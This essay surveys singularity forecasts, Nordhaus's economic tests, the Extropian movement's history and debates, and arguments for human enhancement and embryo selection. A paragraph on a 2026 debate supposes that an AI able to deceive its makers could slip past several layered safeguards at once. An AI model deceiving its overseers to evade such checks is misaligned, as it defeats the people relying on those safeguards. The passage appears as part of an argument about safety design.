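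Reaching 10^26 from the RTX 5090's 4-bit operations would take another 37 doublings, or until about 2074 at one doubling every 16 months. Kurzweil has kept his 2045 date but replaced the curve it came from with a slower one. He could still be right if better software made up for the missing hardware, as it may be doing for the 2029 forecast, but he would need a new argument for that year.

### The singularity in economic statistics

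If technology were approaching a singularity, the economy should eventually show signs of it. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2017) asked what those signs would be. He starts from the fact that an economy needs more than information. People also need goods such as food, and most production also needs labour, energy and materials. The outcome therefore depends on how easily cheap computing can replace those other inputs.

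Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity between computing and labour is 1.25, a 1 per cent fall in the relative price of computing leads firms to use about 1.25 per cent more of it per worker. If a firm splits its budget equally between computing and staff, and computing becomes a thousand times cheaper, computing's share of the budget rises to about 85 per cent. With an elasticity of 0.75, the share falls to about 15 per cent, because computing costs next to nothing and the firm still needs its staff. In that case, even enormous improvements in computing eventually stop mattering for growth, which is limited by the input that improves most slowly.

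Output grows ever faster when the elasticity stays above one. Nordhaus's model has two inputs, capital and labour, and only capital improves. Its share of income rises towards 100 per cent, until output depends almost entirely on capital:

Y = c·A·K

Y is output, K is the stock of capital, A is its quality and c is a constant. Capital is itself something the economy produces. If people save and invest a fraction s of output, then, ignoring wear and tear, the stock grows at this rate:

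(dK/dt)/K = s·Y/K = s·c·A

If quality improves by 10 per cent a year, the growth rate of capital also rises by 10 per cent a year. If the stock is growing by 6 per cent a year when this stage begins, it is growing by 16 per cent a year after ten years and by 44 per cent after twenty. This is double exponential growth, like Kurzweil's, so output never becomes infinite.

In Nordhaus's simulation, with an elasticity of 1.25 and a fixed number of workers, the growth rate exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80 wages are rising by 200 per cent a year, even though workers' share of income is falling towards zero. He treats annual growth of 20 per cent, which doubles an economy in less than four years, as the threshold for an economic singularity.

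### Six tests

Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which end between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| elasticity between capital and labour above one | close to one, and hard to tell apart from it | ambiguous |
| faster productivity growth | a peak in the 1950s, then about 1 per cent a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
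| capital's share of income rising | up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | positive |
| capital growing ever faster than output | the ratio fell slightly | negative |
| information capital, such as software, taking a larger share of all capital | rising, though the share of computers themselves had lately fallen | positive |
| hidden gains showing up in industries outside information technology | no broad improvement | negative |

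Nordhaus used the two positive results to estimate a date. In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If the recent trend continued, capital would reach that share around 2100, plus or minus 20 years, and information capital would take more than a century to reach the same level. His overall estimate was a century or more. In the final version of the paper (2021), he called the conclusion tentative but said that the tests could give early warning.

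The sixth test addresses the common objection that official figures miss the benefits of digital products. FAI reports that Kurzweil makes this objection in the 2024 book. He values the time Americans spent on Facebook in 2020 at the minimum wage and gets $287 billion, and for all social media he gets more than $1 trillion a year. Even on these figures, the benefit of social media equals about 5 per cent of American output that year and, spread over the 15 years in which social media grew up, adds about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. The method probably overstates the benefit, since people who gave up Facebook would do something else they enjoyed.

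### The indicators since 2014

Newer data mostly continue Nordhaus's trends. Labour's share of income in American business outside farming fell to about 54 per cent in 2025, the lowest since official records began in 1947. The remainder, which Nordhaus counted as capital's share, was therefore about 46 per cent, up from a little over 40 in his data. At his rate of increase it would reach 80 per cent in the late 2090s, so another decade of data has hardly changed the projected date.

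Productivity has improved more, with output per hour growing by roughly 2 to 3 per cent a year between 2023 and 2025. That is a clear recovery from the 2010s but no better than the late 1990s. The boom in AI data centres has probably also raised the share of information capital, though part of the spending goes on buildings and power supplies.

In a 2001 essay, Kurzweil wrote that the economy "wants" to grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year and that recessions would probably be shallow and short. FAI found that from 2002 to 2024 American growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic slump. The recession that began in late 2007 was the deepest since the 1930s. Kurzweil left the paragraph containing these claims out of later printings of the essay.

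### Would the tests see it coming?

Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, drew a different lesson from an earlier draft of Nordhaus's paper. The data had contradicted four of the model's six predictions, and in Hanson's reading the best estimates put the elasticity below one, where the model produces no acceleration. He thought the model set a good standard for future work but was far from the only possible model of a singularity, and he asked readers for a simple one that fitted the data better. His criticism also weakens the estimate of a century, because it relies on a model that failed most of its tests.

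Hanson had proposed an alternative in 2001. In his model, output grows by 4.3 per cent a year until machines can do most human jobs. It then grows roughly as fast as computing improves, about 40 per cent a year on his assumptions. Because the change is quick, growth statistics might look ordinary for decades before it.

Nordhaus gives an example that supports the same conclusion. Going from two airline pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last one makes it infinite. Almost all the data behind his elasticities come from machines that still needed a human operator. If AI systems start doing whole jobs alone, the elasticity could rise well above its historical values, and a forecast based on the old value would be far too slow. If a few tasks resist automation for a long time, the old value remains a good guide.

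Readers who took the tests seriously disagreed about how far to trust them. In *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant accepted them as evidence against a singularity soon. On economic arguments alone, this participant would put the chance of one by 2100 at probably less than half, but still saw a meaningful chance of one much earlier. The participant also suggested that population growth may have driven past accelerations, in which case they would not recur as birth rates fall. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900. But it finds no good economic reason to dismiss explosive growth this century, because sufficiently advanced AI would remove the limits behind that steady trend.

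A sudden jump in growth would at least be easy to recognise. FAI fitted a simple statistical model to American growth since late 2020 and projected it through 2027. A single quarter at an annual rate of 10 per cent would fall far outside the normal range, but the 5 per cent that one OpenAI employee had predicted for 2027 would not, so it couldn't show that AI had changed the trend. Elon Musk had predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, which FAI's test should be able to confirm or rule out by the end of 2027.

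## The Extropians and the organised transhumanist movement

Max More and Tom Bell, two graduate students in California, started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, eleven years before Kurzweil published *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. It was for people who wanted to live in the sort of future Kurzweil's book described. More was a British philosopher who had changed his name from Max O'Connor, and Bell wrote as T. O. Morrow. Bell had coined the title as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the measure of disorder in physics. A libertarian transhumanist community, the Extropians, grew up around the magazine and, later, its mailing list.

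### The magazine, the institute and the principles

Reboil's *Extropy*, a wiki page that indexes the magazine, counts 17 issues up to 1996. Neural Archive's *Extropy n.2* lists a 1993 issue with Moravec on minds in cyberspace, the programmer Hal Finney on electronic cash, More on self-transformation and J. Storrs Hall on computers built from molecules. According to *The Extropian Creed* (2000), an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, the magazine had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997.

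More and Bell also founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates it to 1992, but the institute itself gave 1990, as does Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, which dates the email list to 1991. The institute ran five conferences, but Bostrom thinks the list was perhaps more important, because many people first encountered transhumanist ideas there in the mid-1990s. The archive of the original list contains about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people.

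More set out the group's philosophy in a series of revised statements. The Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Extropianism* gives the mnemonic for version 2.5, BEST DO IT SO, which stands for Boundless Expansion, Self-Transformation, Dynamic Optimism, Intelligent Technology and Spontaneous Order. Spontaneous Order is the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea that useful order can arise from people's free dealings without a planner. More later replaced it with "open society", which opposes authoritarian control without requiring support for a free-market programme.

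In the Extropy Institute's *Principles of Extropy*, More defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, functional order, vitality, and capacity and drive for improvement. This definition groups several different qualities under one name, with no way to combine them into a single measure. But he meant the term as a metaphor, not a force of nature, and he invited readers to reject any principle they disliked. He also avoided tying the principles to particular technologies, so an Extropian could consistently dismiss the singularity.

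The Extropy Institute's board voted unanimously to close it in 2006. In *Next Steps* (2006), its president, Natasha Vita-More, told members that the institute had essentially completed its mission. She wanted to concentrate on the "proactionary principle", Max More's alternative to the precautionary principle, which holds back a new technology until there is good evidence that it's safe. In *Chapter's End*, a sympathetic writer at Fight Aging! thought the institute had effectively finished a few years earlier, when it became clear that it wouldn't try to expand. The list continued after the institute closed.

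### Big wins or grunge work

In September 1996, in a thread called "Darwinian Extropy", Dan Clemmensen suggested that superintelligences might all stay in their own solar systems because star travel was a poor use of resources. He thought the first one might be an experimenter combined with a workstation and a lot of software, and that this combination would rapidly improve itself. Hanson, then at Caltech, replied that people, companies and nations can all change quickly, but useful change is much harder. He thought Clemmensen had shown that the scenario was possible, but not that it was plausible.

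Clemmensen then argued that a machine, unlike a person or a company, could understand and reprogram itself. Hanson asked why it should understand itself any better than we do, and added that understanding might not bring much improvement. Clemmensen (1996) accepted in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* that nobody understood human thinking well enough to redesign it, but replied that engineers did understand computers and had doubled their power every 18 months for 30 years. He expected a long series of "big wins", and saw a computer company that uses its current machines to design the next one as a primitive version of this self-improvement.

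Hanson agreed that the doubling would probably continue, but doubted that it depended much on how clever the researchers were. If cleverer researchers, or more of them, made computers improve much faster, companies would compete to hire them. He thought there were plenty of good ideas, and that the big expense was the "grunge work" of trying them out. The amount of that work depended on the size of the market for computers. AI would therefore speed up growth without making it explode.

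The hiring argument is weaker than it looks. A company pays the full cost of an extra researcher, but its customers and rivals get much of the benefit, so it may stop hiring long before more researchers stop being useful. Bloom and his co-authors also later found that the chip industry did hire heavily. Hanson's point about testing is better, since a machine that thinks a thousand times faster must still wait for its experiments to finish.

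In November 1996, in another thread, Hanson wrote that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that each step would take longer, even for smarter beings. Yudkowsky, who was 17, answered with a version of Solomonoff's speed explosion. He argued that once computers do the research, their power doubles every two *subjective* years, so the doublings take 2 calendar years, then 1, then half a year, and so on, for a total of 4 years. He claimed that this speed-up would outpace the difficulty of any task, however that difficulty grew.

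That claim is wrong, because he had fixed the work per doubling at two subjective years, and Hanson was asking whether it would stay fixed. The result depends on how much harder each doubling is than the one before:

| Work needed, compared with the previous doubling | Successive doublings, in years | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| the same | 2, 1, 0.5 | 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 8 years |
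| twice as much | 2, 2, 2 | no limit: ordinary exponential growth |
| three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5 | no limit: growth slows down |

Bloom and his co-authors' figures imply a 14 per cent rise in difficulty for chips, which would make the total about 4.7 years. So Yudkowsky could have kept his conclusion by arguing that the difficulty rises slowly, provided that nothing else, such as building factories, delayed the machines.

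### Two weeks on Vinge's singularity

Hanson organised a more deliberate test in September 1998, a discussion of Vinge's essay. Fifteen of the posts appear in a selection by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Hanson raised two historical objections to the idea that faster processors bring faster progress. Economic growth had sped up greatly over the previous hundred thousand years, although human brains ran no faster. And in the last century processors had become enormously faster, with little effect on growth.

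Finney replied that computers might still be doing too small a share of the world's thinking to matter. If they came to do nearly all of it, with problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might grow as fast as computing did. Hanson thought this was a plausible view of growth, but said it gave a doubling time of perhaps two years, which might not be fast enough for Vinge. Doubling every two years still means growing 41 per cent a year, close to the figure in the growth model Hanson published in 2001.

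Damien Sullivan argued that the singularity had already happened. He wrote that nobody fully understands a Boeing 747, but companies build them by using language, money and law to combine many minds. On this view, direct links between brains would transform individual lives and make companies more efficient, but would not produce anything fundamentally new. Vinge's rough ranking of the possibilities put first a very sudden takeoff among many small, linked computers, and second no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software.

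An exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky during those weeks shows the weakness of the format. Hanson asked where Yudkowsky's estimates of very fast growth came from, if not from comparison with other growing systems. Yudkowsky answered, in effect, that he had designed the machine and was explaining how he thought it would work. Since he hadn't built it, nobody could check it, and the two men had no way to settle their disagreement on the list. They resumed the argument in 2008.

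### Who took part

Messages and articles show that several people who later became influential took part, though there is more evidence for some than for others.

| Person | Trace in the record | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | messages to the list; joined the 1998 discussion | co-founded the World Transhumanist Association and founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | messages from 1996 onwards | co-founded the Singularity Institute |
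| Robin Hanson | messages in 1996; organised the 1998 discussion | economist, known for work on prediction markets |
| Hal Finney | two magazine articles; posts in 1998 | early Bitcoin developer, who received the first transfer |
| Nick Szabo | four magazine articles | developed the idea of smart contracts, agreements that software carries out |
| Wei Dai | keeps an archive of the list on his own website | proposed b-money, a design that the original Bitcoin paper cites |

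Yudkowsky also left evidence of what he took from the group. In *Nanotechnology*, a November 1996 letter to someone who had praised nanotechnology in Fortune magazine, Yudkowsky (1996) mentioned that he subscribed to the list and complained that its members had talked about getting in touch but none had. Three years later, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked how the Extropy Institute and Drexler's Foresight Institute had begun, including who founded them, where their first money came from and what their charters said. He co-founded his own institute the following year. He was evidently looking for a model, though the message doesn't prove that he copied either institute.

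The evidence for other names is much weaker. doc.surf, a reference site, includes Julian Assange, Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil among the mailing list's "notable members" without citing a message from any of them. Tabarrok (2023), in *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, also counts Minsky as a prominent member. Sites copy such lists of names from one another, so repetition may add no evidence. Minsky had some connection with the movement, since the Extropy Institute listed him for its Vital Progress Summit, an online event in 2004, but he could have taken part without reading the mailing list. A dated message in the archive from any of these people would settle whether that person was a member.

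More himself makes the largest claims. In a comment on the newsletter Roots of Progress, he wrote that people in the community had created Bitcoin and developed AI and neural networks. But Rosenblatt was working on neural networks 30 years before the first issue of Extropy, and nobody has established who invented Bitcoin under the name Satoshi Nakamoto. Tabarrok is more careful, calling Finney, Dai and Szabo likely candidates. Whoever Nakamoto was, Dai's proposal and Finney's early work on the software connect the community to Bitcoin.

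### What seven forecasters expected in 1995

In 1995 seven Extropians, including Drexler and Szabo, estimated when various technologies would arrive. In a retrospective on their answers, Tabarrok mentions two of the subjects: indefinite biological lifespans, and machines that consume asteroids and reproduce. As of October 2026, neither exists. The panel was not neutral, since Drexler was already known for proposing self-reproducing machines.

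Some members knew that dated predictions could fail. In December 1996, Gregory Sullivan, in *PREDICTION*, recommended an old article full of extrapolated trends to anyone who liked to put dates on the singularity. One illustration showed a couple dining in a lunar colony with a swimming pool, a zoo and a golf area. The article gave no year for the colony, which Sullivan called a "good move". In March 2001, Randy Smith asked for volunteers to search the archive for all the failed predictions. He had tried it himself, but the search facility was too slow.

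The Extropians did better with technologies that a few programmers could build themselves. Electronic cash, the subject of Finney's 1993 article, now exists, although Bitcoin's public ledger gives users less privacy than he had wanted. Life extension and molecular machines needed laboratories, money and discoveries that enthusiasts couldn't provide.

### Libertarians and social democrats

Journalists noticed the Extropians' politics first. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British Observer, McClellan (1995) described a Californian cult whose members wanted to live forever and to privatise the oceans and the air. The story named Hanson as the group's chief thinker. The Extropians' own introduction for newcomers, *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, described most of them as libertarian and warned that enforced equality leads to stagnation. Reason's *Extropy Institute Closes*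 made the fair point that the institute formally avoided any political philosophy but attracted many libertarians.

Bostrom and the British philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in early 1998 for people of all political views. They also wanted a more academically respectable movement, free of what critics saw as cultishness. Pearce's own programme was to abolish suffering in people and animals, first with drugs and later perhaps by changing their genes.

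The new association had two founding documents. The Transhumanist Declaration, which Bostrom reprints in his history, predicts that technology will radically change the human condition, including ageing, suffering and the limits of the intellect. It asserts a moral right to use technology to extend one's abilities and expresses concern for the well-being of all sentient beings, including animals and any artificial minds. It endorses no party or political platform. It also describes the extinction of intelligent life through advanced technology as a possible tragedy, a worry that is absent from the five Extropian headings. Bostrom wrote most of the second document, a long list of questions and answers, but More contributed to it and over 50 people commented on drafts. The association began with the Extropians' help, and many people belonged to both camps.

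For three years the association was little more than a loose network. In 2001 Bostrom met the philosopher Mark Walker and James Hughes, a sociologist at Trinity College in Connecticut, and Hughes became secretary. Under him the association adopted a constitution, registered as a non-profit and built up local groups. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

Hughes was a social democrat. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he argued that governments should make sure enhancements are safe and that everyone can get them, whereas libertarians mostly wanted governments to leave buyers and sellers alone. The two sides disagreed about who should pay for enhancements and who should check the results, but both believed that people should be free to enhance themselves. They also had the same opponents, such as the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who called transhumanism the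 world's most dangerous idea.

The association's journal gave these arguments a scholarly outlet. It published Hughes on cryonics, Hanson on living in a simulation and, in March 2002, Bostrom's paper on existential risks, the risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank founded in 2004, keeps the journal's contents pages.

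The libertarian reputation outlasted the institute. In *superlative summary* (2007), an exchange on the blog Amor Mundi, one participant agreed that libertarian ideologues were frustrating and common in transhumanist circles. This participant didn't share their ideology, however, and so saw criticism of it as no reason to change position on AI. That argument is right as far as it goes, since whether an intelligence explosion is possible doesn't depend on anyone's politics, though politics may affect which risks people take seriously. By 2013 both camps were contributing to the same book, *The Transhumanist Reader*, which More and Vita-More edited and which has chapters by Hanson and Hughes.

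### What the movement owed to the singularity

Neither Vinge's full essay nor Kurzweil's law could have started the movement, because the essay appeared five years after the first issue of Extropy and Kurzweil didn't publish his law until 1999. Much of the movement's early material came from elsewhere. Cryonics gave members something they could sign up for, and More later ran Alcor, the leading cryonics organisation, for about a decade. Drexler's book proposed a way to repair frozen bodies and described a future of material plenty. The historian McCray (2012) traces the Californian enthusiasm for space colonies and molecular manufacturing to an older faith in industry and machines. The movement took its economics from libertarian writers. The introductory reading list has ten books, among them Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, Richard Dawkins on evolution, Paul Churchland on the mind and *The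 Machinery of Freedom*, David Friedman's case for a society without government.

The idea of superintelligence also reached the Extropians early, through Moravec. The magazine's second issue reviewed his book *Mind Children*, and he later wrote for the magazine. His book gave the Extropians a reason to expect machines as capable as people within their own lifetimes, and Vinge gave them a name for what might follow, "the singularity". These arguments changed the movement's priorities. If a superintelligence could invent everything else, then nanotechnology, longer lives and the repair of cryonics patients might all depend on what it did, and so might human survival. Not everyone accepted this, and in 2005 Bostrom still described transhumanists as divided over whether AI would bring very sudden change.

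The idea of accelerating progress also predates Kurzweil's law. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, first written in April 1997, Bostrom (1997) started from the apparently exponential growth of technology and proposed a new kind of philosophy that would aim to make predictions.

### The old members on AI now

More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated AI online in January 2026, according to *An extropian festival* (2026), a Mindplex review by a writer openly in favour of AI. Yudkowsky, once among the list's keenest advocates of superintelligence, now expects it to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. More stressed the danger of doing without AGI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AGI might help. He has also become sceptical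 of sudden change, and in 2025 he began a series in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, with a post called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity".

Part of this disagreement is about how much a delay would reduce the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.7 per cent of those alive. Even if AGI would end all death at once, which is the most favourable assumption for More, a year's delay would save lives on balance if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. This counts only people now living. Someone who thinks the risk is tiny, or that delay wouldn't reduce it, should side with More. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain with present methods, so for him even a long delay is worthwhile if it gives people time to find better ones.

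The participants also disagreed about how reliable a safeguard has to be. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured several imperfect layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. If the layers fail independently, four that each stop 90 per cent of failures would let through only one in 10,000. But a machine clever enough to deceive its makers might get past all four in the same way, in which case four layers would be little safer than one.

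Turing Church's *A conversation with Max More* is by another former list member, who used to find the old timelines too optimistic. Recent progress in AI has made him far more hopeful that technology will advance quickly, but it has alarmed Yudkowsky.

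## The case for enhancing human beings

The Extropians mostly assumed that more intelligence and longer lives would be good. In the 2000s a few philosophers at Oxford, including Bostrom, Julian Savulescu and Toby Ord, tried to argue for this. They wanted individuals and parents to make the choices about enhancement, and this is also their main answer to the charge that they were reviving eugenics.

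### Which child to have

Savulescu proposed a principle called procreative beneficence in 2001. Savulescu and Kahane (2009) reworded it in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance of the best life*, writing that couples who decide to have a child have "a significant moral reason" to select the one who can be expected, based on their genes, to have the most well-being.

Savulescu's simplest case is a couple with two embryos from in vitro fertilisation (IVF), alike except that one is predisposed to asthma. Most people would choose the other embryo. Savulescu thought the same reasoning applies to genes for intelligence, to the extent that intelligence makes a life go better, even if selecting for them increases social inequality.

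In the asthma case, choosing the other embryo brings a different child into existence rather than sparing the same child asthma. A couple who chose the embryo with the predisposition would harm nobody, provided that the child's life was worth living. So the principle can't rest on harm. It requires a reason to prefer the better of two possible lives even when neither choice makes anyone worse off. People who think that morality is only about effects on particular people will reject the principle.

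Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, objected that Savulescu moved between claiming that parents have some reason to want the best for their children and claiming that they are morally obliged to try to produce the best child possible. The 2009 wording refers only to a reason, as does *Procreative beneficence and in vitro gametogenesis* (Bourne, Douglas and Savulescu, 2012), which applies the principle to eggs and sperm grown in a laboratory. This weaker principle requires much less of parents. Hormone injections, an operation to collect eggs and a bill of many thousands of dollars are reasons against IVF, and for a couple who could conceive without it, they may easily outweigh a few IQ points.

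Critics from the disability movement object to the idea of a "best" child. Adrienne Asch, a bioethicist who was blind, argued that selection against a disability treats one trait as if it were the whole person, and that it expresses a hurtful attitude to people who have it. Much of what makes a disability bad for someone also comes from stairs, poor schools and prejudice, which selection does not change. Outsiders may also misjudge how good life with a disability is. In a 1999 study by Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger, 54 per cent of people with serious disabilities described their quality of life as good or excellent.

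Savulescu and Kahane accept part of this. They count a condition as a disability only to the extent that it makes a person's life go worse in that person's circumstances, so the same condition may be a disability in one place and not in another. This answers the complaint that they treat every unusual body as defective, but it makes the principle harder to follow, because parents would have to predict the society their child will grow up in.

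Defenders of selection can answer the charge that it sends a hurtful message by pointing to folic acid, which pregnant women take to prevent spina bifida without insulting anyone who has it. Asch's side can fairly reply that folic acid makes a particular child healthier, whereas selection rejects an embryo because of a single trait. Whether that difference matters depends largely on whether an embryo is already someone, and people who think it isn't will find the objection much weaker.

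### Five points up, five points down

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suspected that many people oppose enhancement because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable power than others. Among those with reliable power, 60 per cent wanted to keep their service and 6 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable one. Among those with unreliable power, 58 per cent wanted to keep their service and 6 per cent preferred the reliable one.

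Suppose a safe, cheap treatment would raise average intelligence by five IQ points on today's scale, from 100 to 105. A critic expects bad results overall, perhaps because cleverer people would get bored sooner or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord test this view by asking the critic whether it would be good to lower the average to 95. Hardly anyone thinks so. But a critic who rejects both changes believes that society would be worse off at either 95 or 105, which puts today's average at or near a peak. Few points on a curve are peaks, so the critic needs to explain why this one is. Without an explanation, Bostrom and Ord infer that the critic's view probably reflects status quo bias.

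The test provides a quick answer to the common objection that intelligence only helps people get ahead of others, so nobody would gain if everyone became more intelligent. If that were true, nobody would lose if everyone's IQ fell by five points, which is hard to believe of a society that needs doctors and engineers.

Bostrom and Ord consider several other possible reasons to oppose raising human intelligence. One is that evolution would already have made people more intelligent if that were an improvement. They reply that bigger brains used to require scarce food and made birth more dangerous, whereas food is now plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. Evolution also favours having descendants, which isn't the same as living well. Another possible reason is that the change would cost too much, as converting the United States to metric units might. They reply that school curricula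 would need rewriting only once, while the benefits would be permanent.

On risk, Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, early relatives of human beings, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen literature or medicine. This example is less convincing because they chose a case that has turned out well, at least so far, and the same intelligence also produced nuclear weapons. They argue more convincingly that uncertainty alone doesn't favour the status quo, since the surprises could be good.

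Bostrom and Ord admit most of the reversal test's limits. Making everyone four inches taller might bring no net benefit, they say, because clothes, vehicles and buildings fit people as they are. Today's average height can therefore be close to the best one simply because society has adapted to it. Someone could argue the same about intelligence, and the test wouldn't settle the matter.

The test is also weaker for large changes, a point conceded in a footnote. You can consistently believe that an IQ of 105 would be better than 100 and that 200 would be worse, because the best level could lie somewhere in between. The test therefore supports a modest rise in intelligence much better than it supports becoming posthuman, which most transhumanists hoped for.

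The reversal test also applies to some objections based on inequality. If only the rich could afford the treatment, a critic who objects should say whether it would be better for the rich to suffer slight brain damage. But for people whose welfare is average, a change in either direction makes society less equal, so the critic can explain why they oppose both.

### The poisoned water supply

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is meant for critics who still appeal to risk or transition costs. In their thought experiment, a chemical in the water supply threatens to lower everyone's intelligence, say by five points. Doctors have a safe treatment that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, so people take it and the average stays at 100. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, and the average will rise to 105 if people do nothing. Bostrom and Ord ask whether people should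 then poison the water to prevent the rise.

Almost everyone says no. But a society that reaches 105 this way faces the same boredom, new weapons and outdated school curricula as one that gets there directly, so a critic who accepts the rise in the first case needs a reason to reject it in the second. This makes the double test harder for critics to answer than the simple one, because a judgement about the poison should already take those problems into account.

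One objection to the argument is that some people may refuse to poison the water because they think poisoning is wrong whatever its results, in which case their refusal doesn't show that they think 105 is better. Bostrom and Ord set such principles aside and discuss only consequences. Another objection is that the story gives people years of experience with the treatment before they have to decide, while people considering direct enhancement have none. This difference would matter in a real decision, but not in the example, where the treatment is assumed to be safe.

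### Gifts, designers and equal dignity

In his 2004 article *The Case against Perfection*, the political philosopher Michael Sandel objected mainly to the attitude behind enhancement. He thought parents should appreciate children as gifts and be "open to the unbidden", and that enhancing them expresses a wish for mastery. He also feared that enhancement could weaken solidarity. People who see their talents as luck have a reason to share the rewards with the less lucky, and they might lose that reason if talents became a matter of choice.

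Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that Sandel may pass the reversal test. He seems to think that parents already have too much influence over their children, so he isn't defending the status quo. *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) offers a better reply, though it was aimed at Leon Kass, a bioethicist who also wanted respect for nature's gifts. Bostrom argues that cancer, malaria and dementia are gifts of nature too, and that we are right to refuse them.

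Sandel accepts medicine because it restores natural abilities instead of overriding them. But vaccination is hard to fit into that distinction, since it gives healthy people a resistance they never had. This objection does not address his worry that enhancement would weaken solidarity. That worry is a prediction about how people would behave, and nobody has good evidence either way.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that people who know someone else programmed their hereditary features might feel less free to choose their own lives, and would not stand in an equal relation to the person who had done it. Bostrom replies that such people have as much choice as those whose genes came about by chance, and possibly more, since health, intelligence and self-control open up more kinds of life than they close off. He adds that predictions in the 1970s of severe psychological damage to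 children conceived by IVF proved false.

The IVF comparison is only partly relevant, because parents who used IVF had not chosen their children's traits. Bostrom's point about general abilities is stronger. A child selected for intelligence can still become a carpenter, but one selected to be a violinist may feel more bound by the parents' plan. Habermas's argument also fits genetic engineering better than embryo selection, in which parents choose among combinations of genes produced by chance.

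Francis Fukuyama worried that if enhancement gave some people more than the ordinary human endowment, others might lose the status they have now. Liberal democracy depends on the idea that all human beings have the same basic dignity, which he traced to a human essence he called "Factor X".

Bostrom distinguishes dignity as moral status, the right to a basic level of respect, from dignity as excellence of character, which people already have in very different degrees. He sees no reason why posthumans couldn't have both. Moral status can also be extended to new groups without taking it away from others, as Western societies did with women, men without property and non-white people.

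That history is encouraging, but it supports Bostrom's argument less than he suggests. The excluded groups had the same capacities as everyone else, and campaigners could say so, whereas enhanced people would really be different. Modern societies give equal rights to people with severe intellectual disabilities, at least in law, which is better evidence for his view. As Bostrom says, laws that protect the weak don't depend on everyone having equal abilities. For example, the tallest 90 per cent of the population don't gang up on the shortest 10 per cent, though they could.

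### The best of ten embryos

Embryo selection is the form of genetic enhancement closest to ordinary medicine. A couple has several embryos from IVF, a laboratory reads their DNA, and each gets a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of a very large number of genetic differences. The couple then uses the embryo with the highest score. The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is:

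gain = (expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution) × (standard deviation of predicted scores among siblings)

The best of ten embryos is expected to be 1.54 standard deviations above their average in genetic potential for IQ. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) took one standard deviation to be 7.5 IQ points, so the expected gain from selecting that embryo is 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

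Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) reached a much smaller estimate in *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility*. They simulated the children of 500 randomly matched couples, using the genomes of young Greek men whose cognitive abilities other researchers had tested. Choosing the best of ten embryos with the genetic predictors available then gained about 3 IQ points, and choosing the best of five, a more typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5.

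Both calculations use essentially the same formula but differ in how accurate they assume the score to be. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ (a measure of how much people differ), its predictions have a standard deviation of 15 × √R² across the population. Because siblings share parents, their predictions have half that variance under random mating, so the standard deviation is divided by √2. Shulman and Bostrom's 7.5 points corresponds to a score that explains half the variance in IQ, roughly what a perfect reading of the relevant genes might achieve. The score that Karavani and colleagues used explained 4.3 per cent.

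| Share of IQ variance the score explains | Standard deviation among siblings | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.5 points | 8.7 points | 11.5 points |
| 33% | 6.1 | 7.1 | 9.4 |
| 16.4% | 4.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |
| 4.3% | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The 33 per cent row is close to the upper limit that *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, an online cost-benefit analysis, gives for scores based on common genetic variants. The 16.4 per cent figure comes from *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability*, which tested a new score on volunteers in UK Biobank, a large British health study, including 4,642 pairs of siblings. After correcting for the unreliability of the short cognitive tests, the score's developers put the association among siblings at about 0.45, which implies a gain of about 7 points from ten embryos. The score is part of a commercial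 product, and the developers haven't fully disclosed how they built it. They report that a benchmark score made from public data supports their conclusions.

A sceptical essay, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, calculates that choosing among ten embryos with the best possible predictor of this type would gain about 6 points. The sellers and at least one critic now give surprisingly similar estimates. They disagree more about whether such a predictor exists yet and whether 6 points is a lot.

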